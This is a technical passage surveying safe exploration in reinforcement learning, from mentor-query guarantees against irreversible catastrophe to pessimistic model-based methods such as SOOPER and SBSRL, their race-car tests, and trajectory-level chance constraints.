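The left side is the change in safety at x if the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ instead of the one for x. The assumption limits this change to L times the distance between the two inputs. It resembles SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, which limits how much safety differs between actions, but it concerns how well advice transfers between situations. The agent doesn't need to know L, although a larger L weakens its guarantee. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to treat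 the two spots as far apart.

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, a few questions are not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. In their construction, inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one. The risk is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges, so the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A question about one section gives no information about any other.

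Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent can only guess in those, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess has an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

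The mentor's policy in this example has no pattern to learn. The positive theorem assumes that the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes have no lasting effect. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because a rule that brakes for the farther of two obstacles must also brake for the nearer one. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections. If the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, the same result holds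 for arbitrary inputs.

The algorithm combines a standard online learner with a test for unfamiliar inputs. The learner proposes an action based on the mentor's past answers. The agent looks for the most similar past input for which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. Otherwise it follows the proposal. The learner keeps mistakes rare, and the distance test keeps the added risk of each mistake small.

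### From online learning to irreversible environments

That result doesn't cover reward, and it evaluates the mentor on the inputs that the agent encounters, so an agent that made a mistake would be compared with a mentor in the same bad state. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues removes both limitations for MDPs without resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent in Hell is compared with a mentor in Heaven. The proof uses three reductions to convert an ordinary online learner into an agent for this problem.

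The first reduction limits how often the learner gets feedback. An ordinary online learner sees the correct action after every step. The new version queries for it in about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learns only from those. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes on average at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes in T steps. With T = 100 million, k = 1 million and R(k) = 10, the bound is 1,000 mistakes.

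The second reduction adds the test for unfamiliar states. If the agent follows the learner only when a relevant earlier answer is within distance ε, each mistake raises the probability of catastrophe by at most Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the 1,000 mistakes add at most 0.1 to the total risk. For states on a line of length 1, the test requires only tens of thousands of extra questions, far fewer than the million random questions.

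The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that an agent whose added risk of catastrophe is small must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. In an MDP, local generalization means that using the mentor's advice from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance. In the example, these changes total at most 0.1 over the whole run. At any time, the agent's chance of being in a given set of states therefore differs from the mentor's by at most 0.1. Even if one deviation could eliminate all later reward, the expected loss from ending up in worse states is at most 0.1 · T. Choosing worse actions in those states adds at most 1,000 to the loss, one unit for each mistake.

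A loss of up to 10% of the maximum reward is not impressive after a million questions. But the guarantee improves with the length of the run. With a trillion steps, a billion random questions and ε = 0.000001, the same calculation limits the loss to about 1%, if R(k) is still 10. In general, for states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

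apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. This is slower than T for every n, though only barely when n is large.

This transfer theorem turns a learner designed for problems where actions have no lasting effect into one for problems with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. Plaut and colleagues describe it as the first guarantee of its kind for infinite state spaces. In Heaven or Hell, the agent starts with no earlier answers, so it asks, and a good mentor sends it to Heaven. In the corridor, a mentor who knows where the one-way door leads never uses it, and the agent can learn to avoid the door without entering cell 3.

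This result depends on the mentor and on the similarity between states. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor is reckless or timid may be no better. SafeOpt, by contrast, guarantees that every trial meets a fixed safety threshold. The agent must also observe the state fully, know the class that contains the mentor's policy, and measure distances between states exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

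### An advisor who only has to be sane

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) allows the agent to become better than the advisor it asks for help. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor "ε-sane". In a bandit problem every action is safe in this sense, so with five actions, an advisor who picks uniformly at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.2.

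The agent starts with N hypotheses, each specifying how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if it were true. Before acting, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from the result. It discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, which carries a small risk of discarding the true one.

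With a discount factor γ, the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that its total regret against the optimal policy grows at most like this horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegated actions at most roughly like the horizon to the power 1/4. Both bounds also grow like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about a million steps, even ignoring other constants. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions, so the agent could eventually ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues also assume finitely many actions, but they allow infinitely many states and need no finite list of hypotheses. They guarantee only that their agent matches its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum.

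A sane advisor may be a mediocre performer but can never make an irreversible mistake. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic for humans and that it rules out using the agent to prevent catastrophes that people could not avoid themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper* (2019), mentions a later variant in which the agent can prevent such catastrophes.

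*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the restriction to finite environments and needs no measure of distance. Its agent considers every computable environment, including ones with a huge negative reward that the true environment never gives. After a history of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls below a fixed level, and also at random times that become rarer. The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. If the negative reward is large enough, the agent also never causes a given type of event before a mentor has done so.

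The necessary penalty doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, so for a 100-bit program it is about 10³⁰ times a constant. The agent is also not computable, so nobody can run it as defined. And it avoids all simple kinds of new event, including good ones that the mentors lack the skill to bring about.

### Can a safe seed replace the mentor?

Researchers who certify safe sets can reply that a safe seed and smoothness already let their agents avoid irreversible harm without asking for help. Heaven or Hell is impossible to solve only because nothing about the two actions indicates where they lead.

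Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, make this reply precise in a bandit problem. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive at one familiar input, the origin, and changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible loss is small near the origin and grows with distance.

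The agent always abstains at distances greater than about ln T. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the data show that committing there is harmful. With L = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, this limits the loss from any single trial to about 14, which is bad for one step but small when averaged over all of them. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero without a mentor.

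The same paper shows that the reply fails when every input lies at distance T from the origin. Committing might then always earn 1 or always lose LT − 1, and both possibilities fit the smoothness assumption. An agent that commits even once risks a loss proportional to T, while one that never commits may miss a reward of 1 at every step. This is Heaven or Hell again, because the seed is too far away to give useful information. Liaw and Plaut also note that their model has no inescapable states. The agent can tolerate a loss of 14 only because it can continue afterwards.

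SafeMDP handles inescapable states by requiring that the agent be able to return from any state it enters, which the agent can check because it is given exactly where each move leads. In the version of Heaven or Hell with a waiting action, the agent would wait forever, because it could not return from either place. This is safe but gives up half the reward. A mentor who knows the way to Heaven can do better, and can also direct an agent to a safe region beyond a gap that the agent could never certify by itself.

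The safe-set reply therefore works when danger increases gradually with distance from the seed, the agent can abstain or return, and the user accepts the best behaviour within the region the agent can certify as safe. A rover among gentle slopes may meet these conditions. The conditions fail when hazards are sudden, as with cliffs, or when the only good option is irreversible.

Smoothness is also necessary when the agent has a mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that without local generalization, an agent can fail to avoid catastrophe even if it asks for help and the mentor's policy is easy to learn. A seed is also outside help, which someone provides before learning starts. Kosoy argues that avoiding traps always requires prior knowledge, which people can either write down as a formal specification or supply while the agent learns. Writing it down spares them from answering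 many questions, but Kosoy prefers supplying it during learning because much of what people know is partly intuitive and hard to formalize.

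## The case for uncertainty penalties in deep reinforcement learning

Neural networks let an agent learn from camera images or the dozens of measurements that describe a moving robot, but the safety proof no longer applies, because their confidence intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true values with a known probability. Some researchers hold that an agent should still act on pessimistic estimates, because an agent that avoids actions whose effects it cannot predict should have fewer accidents than one that trusts its best guess, even if the probability of an accident is unknown. These methods still need the prior knowledge that Kosoy considers unavoidable, and they mostly get it from a cautious policy or recorded data.

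### Overestimating the danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method that directly makes the agent pessimistic about danger. A network called a safety critic estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s. The critic's only safety information is whether the agent has failed, for instance whether a walking robot has fallen over.

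An ordinary critic can easily underestimate the danger of actions that are rare in its data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective, which raises the danger estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. The two effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, while an action that the policy favours but has hardly tried gets an inflated estimate. Before each move, the agent draws actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated danger is below a threshold. If 100 attempts produce none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate, so it sometimes takes an action that exceeds the threshold.

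The theorem limits the failure probability after each policy update to

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ) · γm/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the target failure probability, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, κ limits how far one update may change the policy, and m is the largest change that the new policy's choice of action makes to the failure probability in any state. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400m, which exceeds 1 when m is above 0.0007. The bound is then informative only if Δ is large enough to offset that term, and measuring Δ requires knowing the true failure probabilities.

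In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But even with χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors early in training. The critic learns what failure is only from examples, so the agent has to fail a few times.

### Pessimism about the environment

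ActSafe, an algorithm by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), learns a model of the environment and uses it pessimistically. It keeps a set of all models consistent with the data and runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of them. For a fixed number of episodes, it picks the policies with the least certain outcomes among those that pass this test, which enlarges the set of policies that pass. After that it maximizes reward. As, Sukhija and colleagues prove that when the model is a Gaussian process, all the policies ActSafe runs stay within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. In simulations with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no costs while exploring, but a version that relied on the model's average prediction did.

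For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The method then takes the worst case over the members of the ensemble instead of over all plausible models. Newly initialized networks contain no information about the environment, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data, but it drops the bandit requirement that even the first trial be safe. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with, but it still exceeded the limit once in one of three harder tasks with rare rewards.

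### How SOOPER decides when to stop exploring

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious policy π̂ instead of an unsafe warm-up. An engineer can train π̂ in a simulator or on recorded data. Wendl and colleagues assume that π̂ meets the budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts. They also assume that, from every state, π̂ incurs no more cost than the best safe policy. The second assumption is demanding because exploration can take the agent to states that π̂ would never enter. For example, a policy that has only driven slowly must also be able to take over safely when the car is going fast.

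SOOPER learns a model that gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each state variable. From these it computes a pessimistic cost,

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ],

for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π̂ from then on. The expectation uses the mean prediction, ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the uncertainties, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent then goes through these steps in every episode:

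1. The exploring policy proposes an action a for the current state s.
2. The agent adds γᵗQ(s, a) to the discounted cost it has already incurred in this episode.
3. If the sum is below the budget d, it takes the action.
4. If not, it switches to π̂ and follows it until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 5 and a car has already incurred a cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, the model predicts that the proposed action followed by π̂ would cost another 1, and the uncertainties along the way add up to 0.1. With λ = 10, the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the car takes the proposed action. A bolder action with the same predicted cost but a total uncertainty of 0.3 would give 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and the car would switch to π̂. It would switch because the prediction is too uncertain, even though the predicted cost of 3 is within the budget.

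The exploring policy learns in imagined episodes generated by the model, where crashes do no harm. An imagined episode ends whenever the real agent would switch, and the exploring policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that π̂ would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch wherever it can do better than π̂. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to gather data that will shrink the penalty later. Without these early endings, the agent still ran up high costs on two simulated tasks because it got no signal that its plans would trigger the switch.

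### What the penalty has to cover

The penalty must be large enough to cover everything that could follow from a wrong prediction. Wendl and colleagues derive the weight

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/ν,

where n is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the confidence bounds, ν is the standard deviation of the random noise in the environment, and C is at least the highest cost of a single step. The product of (1 + √n), β and ‖σ‖ limits the error in the predicted next state. Dividing by ν compares the error with the noise, because an error much smaller than the noise hardly changes the probabilities of the next states. The factor Cγ/(1 − γ) is the most that all later steps could cost. OptPess-LP raises its cost estimates for the same reason, but it covers errors in a table of transition probabilities.

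For C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and ν = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1, so the agent could rarely explore until its model was extremely accurate. In practice, λ is a setting to tune. On a simulated pole-balancing task, larger values kept the agent within its budget more reliably but earned less reward.

The safety theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next-state function lies within β · σ of the mean prediction for every state and action in every episode. Under this assumption, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget, although the cost of a single run can exceed it.

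The proof is by induction over the steps of an episode. At the start, the agent can follow π̂ and stay within the budget, by assumption. The test for a proposed action counts both the cost of the action and the worst-case cost of following π̂ afterwards, so after an action that passes, the agent can still switch to π̂ and stay within the budget on average. If it never switches, its expected total cost also stays within the budget. The policy π̂ thus serves as both the safe seed and the way back that SafeMDP searches for on its map.

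A second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes at the order of Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is the most information the data could give about the environment. This bound counts the reward lost in every episode, while ActSafe's reward guarantee covers only its final policy. A truly safe policy triggers the switch only because of the penalty, so the loss shrinks as the model improves. However, the bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), and whether it does depends on the kernel and the number of dimensions.

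### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

SOOPER's experiments use an ensemble of neural networks, and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. Wendl and colleagues report that this gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, and they point to methods for recalibrating them. But their theorems assume that the estimates are calibrated, and they don't prove this for ensembles.

The danger is that the networks share an error. Suppose five networks predict that a car's speed will be 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.014. If the true speed is 1.2, the mean prediction is off by about 14 standard deviations. A larger λ can make up for a spread that is always too small by the same factor. It helps less if the factor varies from place to place, because a λ large enough for the worst places would stop the agent from exploring anywhere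 else.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The networks tended to disagree more where the ensemble's errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of the true values over that horizon lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normally distributed, the predicted standard deviation would have to be about 17 times as large to be calibrated.

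Part of this comes from the design of that ensemble. At each step, all five networks receive their average prediction as input, so differences between their predictions cannot build up over time. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The networks also share an internal component, which limits the ways their predictions can differ. The first problem affects SOOPER's penalty less, because the penalty adds up single-step uncertainties and relies on λ to cover the later consequences. Still, Singh found that in every ensemble measured, the errors were too large relative to the spread of predictions, even after one step.

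Rescaling the published ensemble's spread by a factor fitted to other recordings corrected its coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. Coverage at two matters more for safety, since the rare large errors cause the accidents. Singh trained no policy, so the test does not show how many accidents would result from using such a spread. It also covered only one robot and one way of walking.

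Exploration also takes an agent to states unlike those in its data, where calibration is harder. Researchers usually hope that networks will agree where they have data and disagree where they have none. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, relies on this pattern but rescales the disagreement because its size depends on the task. It does this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that a chosen share of similar cases will fall below.

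A threshold of this kind gives a guarantee only for familiar cases. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes one that limits how often a safety filter mistakes a familiar movement for an unfamiliar one. The dangerous mistake is to treat an unfamiliar movement as familiar, and this happened often with the strict version of the threshold because it was too high in practice.

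Models that learn from images can have a worse problem. Many of them compress each image into a short internal description and predict how that description will change. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, started such models in unfamiliar states on simulated control tasks and let them predict 50 steps ahead. The predictions drifted back towards familiar situations, so the ensemble's networks disagreed less even though the real error stayed high. The predicted rewards could also be too high. An ordinary ensemble that used measured positions and speeds did better because, although its predictions became unstable, its disagreement rose with the error.

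ActSafe's version for images uses the type of model that Berger and colleagues studied, so taking the worst case over its ensemble could miss the states where pessimism matters most. SOOPER's image experiment uses a different model, so their finding may not apply to it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking uncertainty estimates in the rare conditions where an agent will rely on them. This is sound advice for a model built in advance, but it is hard to follow for an agent that explores safely, because collecting the data may mean visiting the states that the uncertainty estimate is supposed to help it avoid. A simulator can supply some of this data, to the extent that it resembles reality.

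### Constraints on every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that penalties like SOOPER's are often too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL, checks a policy against a number of complete models instead. At the start it draws M random functions from a Gaussian process, each of which is a possible version of the environment. As data come in, it clips these functions to the current confidence bounds. In each episode it then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean prediction that satisfies two conditions:

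1. Its expected cost is at most d − Δ in every one of the M sampled models.
2. The total uncertainty along its path is at least a set amount, so that the agent learns something.

The second condition replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus. It has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, and the learning phase ends once no policy can satisfy it.

The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be within a small distance ζ of the true environment for every state and action. A policy's true expected cost can then exceed its cost in that model by at most

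Δ = ζ · √d_x · T² · C_max/σ_w,

where d_x is the number of state variables, T is the length of an episode, C_max is the highest cost of one step, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. Tightening the budget by Δ covers this difference. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs then has an expected cost of at most d. The agent does not need to know which sample is the close one, because the policy has to pass in all of them.

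The number of samples must satisfy

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

The exponential is a lower bound on the probability that a single random model is close enough. B bounds how far the true environment departs from the initial mean prediction, in the kernel's measure of roughness. exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The factor d_x appears because all the state variables must be close at once.

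If d_x = 4, B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, the exponent is −4 × (2 + 3) = −20, so each sample has a guaranteed chance of about 2 in a billion of being close enough. To have a 95% chance of at least one such sample, SBSRL needs about 3.0/(2.06 × 10⁻⁹), or 1.5 billion samples. The experiments used 30 with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. With 30 samples, the formula guarantees only about a 6 in 100 million chance of a close one.

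A value of 3 for φ(ζ) is also optimistic. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the noise is 0.1, a step costs at most 1, and the budget can be tightened by no more than 10. Then ζ must be below 0.00005. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a function drawn from the prior lies that close to zero at even one given point is about 0.00004, so φ(ζ) is at least 10. The formula then requires more than 10²¹ samples.

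Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. This is plausible because it is enough for the policy to be at least as unsafe in one sample as in reality, even if no sample is an accurate copy of the environment. If the real environment were one more random draw from the same distribution, a policy chosen in advance would be less safe in reality than in all M samples with a probability of at most 1/(M + 1), which is about 3% for M = 30 and 17% for M = 5. However, SBSRL chooses its policy to be safe in these particular samples, which raises the risk, and a real robot is not a random draw from a Gaussian process.

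In the neural version, the five ensemble members replace the sampled functions. Vignola and colleagues call this version "an empirical heuristic" to which the theorems do not apply.

### Simulations and a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained π̂ in simulators with altered physics and then let SOOPER continue learning with the original physics, in five tasks with five random seeds each. They compared it with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard methods, CRPO and primal-dual optimization, which don't guarantee safety during learning. Only SOOPER kept its average cost over 128 trajectories within the budget in all tasks. It also did so when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions on a scale from −1 to 1, although π̂ had never encountered them.

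The cautious policy also helped the agent learn. In a navigation task with a small target, SOOPER started from a policy trained on a larger target and learned faster than a method whose backup policy only braked. Two versions that had to learn their exploring policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward across five seeds while the measured cost stayed within the budget. The cost also stayed within the budget in a second experiment with five seeds, where the starting policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

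Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a similar car, running three seeds of 75 episodes each and starting from 25,000 recorded steps. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, so a safe run could include collisions. SBSRL stayed within the budget and improved on its starting policy. With the same initial data, a version that applied the constraint only to the ensemble's average prediction incurred higher costs during training.

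The comparison gave similar results in simulation. With Gaussian processes, the mean-only version violated the constraint in both test tasks, while SBSRL never did in five seeds. With neural networks, Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL 25 times on each of five tasks, combining five sets of initial training with five seeds of further learning. SBSRL met the constraints in every run, while MBPO, a standard method without added pessimism, violated them in some tasks. When they varied the ensemble size on one task, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles widened the safety margin but slightly reduced reward.

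Even the results with Gaussian processes do not test the theorem directly. The main experiments drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following complete sampled functions, and the proof does not cover this shortcut. In a separate test, a variant that drew new functions every episode broke the constraint on the cart-pole task. The reported mean violation across five seeds is 0.0057 with a standard deviation of 0.0127, a ratio that arises only if exactly one seed had a violation. That seed's violation was small, averaging about 0.03 against a limit of 1.5.

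The mean-only comparisons are the best evidence for pessimism in deep reinforcement learning. The penalized and mean-only agents have the same networks and starting data, so the difference in cost comes from how they use the ensemble's disagreement. This supports the claim that a badly calibrated penalty is better than none, but it does not establish how often the penalized agent will fail.

### What an absence of failures can show

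A few runs without a failure are compatible with a high failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 (SBSRL's race car) | 63% |
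| 5 (SOOPER's race car, per experiment) | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A car that failed in 45% of training runs would still complete five runs without a failure about one time in 20. The experiments therefore cannot rule out such a rate, though these figures do not show that it is likely. The figures also favour the two algorithms, because both papers plot the car's cost averaged across seeds, and that average can stay within the budget even when one run exceeds it.

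Counting episodes instead of runs gives the same upper limit on the risk of failure per run. SBSRL's car drove 225 episodes. If all were independent and none failed, the upper limit would be 1.3% per episode. But a training run has 75 episodes, and a 1.3% risk in each gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, the same figure as before. The 25 simulated runs per task are not fully independent either, since groups of five share the same initial training. If poor initial training were the main cause of failures, the 25 runs would count as only five independent ones, and the limit would be closer to 45% than to 11%.

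To support a failure rate of at most 5% by testing alone, a team would need 59 training runs without a failure, or 4,425 episodes at 75 per run. That is feasible in simulation but laborious with a real car. The result would hold only for the same car, floor and starting data. On a more slippery floor, the car would respond differently to the same commands, and the team would have to repeat the test.

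## Does a guarantee for each step cover the whole trajectory?

Theorems about safe learning usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ, but they differ in what this probability refers to. The difference becomes large once an agent takes many steps. An algorithm can make any of three promises:

1. Each step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. All steps are safe together with probability at least 1 − δ.
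3. The expected total cost stays within a budget b.

A guarantee for each step is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole trajectory. If each step has an independent 1% risk of being unsafe, the chance that 100 steps are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk of at least one unsafe step is about 63%. This is why Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of surviving each step instead of averaging them. If the risks are not independent, the total risk can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if all the unsafe steps fall in the same 1% of runs, for instance because a sensor was broken from the start. It is 100% if every run contains exactly one unsafe step at a random time, since each step is then unsafe in only 1% of runs.

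The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, holds in all these cases. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A risk of 0.01% per step therefore keeps the total risk over 100 steps to at most 1%. If the risks are independent, the total is 0.995%, so the bound is nearly exact in that case.

### One event covers every round of SafeOpt

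SafeOpt's guarantee is already of the second kind, because the single event in its proof covers the confidence intervals in all rounds. People often make the mistake of applying this calculation to SafeOpt and concluding that its guarantee weakens after many trials. Of 1,000 learners with δ = 0.05, at least 950 would on average never try an unsafe action, however long they ran. If every trial instead carried a separate 5% risk, only about six of the 1,000 would get through 100 trials without trying one.

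In principle, covering all future rounds requires only moderately wider confidence intervals. For example, a learner can allow a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) in round t, and these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. For a single estimate with normally distributed errors and δ = 0.05, the interval would extend 2.2 standard deviations to each side in round 1 and 4.7 in round 100.

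The formula in the SafeMDP theorem is much more cautious. Turchetta and colleagues set

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where B limits the roughness of the safety function and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give. With δ = 0.05 and γₜ = 1, the interval extends about 90 standard deviations to each side in the first round. That explains why their experiment used a per-iteration bound instead. In the paper on SafeExpOpt-MDP, Wachi and colleagues also derive the safety probability for one state at a time and set βₜ = 2. The interval then extends 1.4 standard deviations, and a state whose lower bound lies exactly on the threshold is unsafe with a probability of about 8%. Like the constant width in the first drone experiment, this does not guarantee any particular total.

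With the theorem's βₜ, SafeMDP's guarantee covers the whole path because moves are deterministic, so the agent follows exactly the path it planned. Making more moves between two measurements adds no risk, because the agent's bounds are either right for all the states it crosses or already wrong before it moves.

### Risk that no data can remove

The probability δ measures the learner's ignorance. When moves have random outcomes, there is a second risk, which remains even if the learner knows everything. Suppose an agent waiting in cell 2 of the corridor has a 0.1% chance per step of slipping through the one-way door. Its chance of slipping through within 100 steps is 9.5%. With more data, the agent could estimate the per-step chance more precisely, but it could reduce the risk only by waiting somewhere else.

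Shi and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-NEW, avoids this risk by allowing an action only if all its possible outcomes are safe. That works if the outcomes are limited, as when a robot can slip by at most one cell. If a gust of wind can in principle push a drone any distance, no action meets this condition. The user must then accept some risk and decide how much.

A trajectory-level chance constraint sets this limit for the whole trajectory:

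P( s₁, s₂, …, s_H are all safe ) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is over the random moves under a given policy, H is the number of steps, and ε is the accepted risk. Control theorists call this condition a joint chance constraint. If the learner's bounds are correct with probability 1 − δ, and its policy meets the constraint whenever those bounds are correct, the total risk in one episode is at most δ + ε.

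Joint chance constraints have received little attention in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists only four methods for them, compared with more than twenty for limits on expected total cost. According to the survey, problems with joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most methods approximate the constraints or make strong assumptions.

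### Why the constraint does not split into steps

Standard planning methods work backwards from the last step and need an objective that is a sum over steps, such as an expected total cost. The probability of at least one unsafe step is not such a sum, because it depends on how often unsafe steps occur in the same run. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two policies and three steps. The first policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe. The second has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. Adding up the risk at each step gives 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, although the first is less likely to become unsafe.

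The best action can also depend on the past. Once a trajectory has contained an unsafe state, the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint in that episode, so the optimal policy only minimizes cost from then on. If the agent had reached the same state safely, the optimal policy would still take safety into account. A policy that uses only the current state can't treat these two cases differently.

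Only an actual violation changes the policy in this way. An agent that has just taken a large risk and survived has no reason to be more careful than one that reached the same state at the same time by a safe route, because their futures are identical. If the constraint instead limits the chance that a total cost exceeds a budget, an agent that has used most of its budget must be more careful than one that has used none.

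### Risk allocation

The oldest solution is to use the union bound and give each step its own share of the risk. Equal shares are usually wasteful. If a robot takes 100 steps and only two of them lead through narrow passages, it makes more sense to allow a 0.5% risk for each passage and none elsewhere than to allow 0.01% for every step.

Ono, Pavone, Kuwata and Balaram used this idea in 2015 to plan for robotic spacecraft and rovers. According to Schmid and colleagues, their method adds a penalty λ to the cost of every unsafe step and then plans as usual. The planner takes a risk only where doing so saves more than λ times the probability of failure, which allocates the risk automatically. The method raises λ until the step risks sum to at most ε. By the union bound, the resulting policy also meets the trajectory-level constraint. However, the method assumes that the unsafe states are known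 in advance, as Wachi and colleagues point out in the SafeExpOpt-MDP paper, so it cannot replace exploration.

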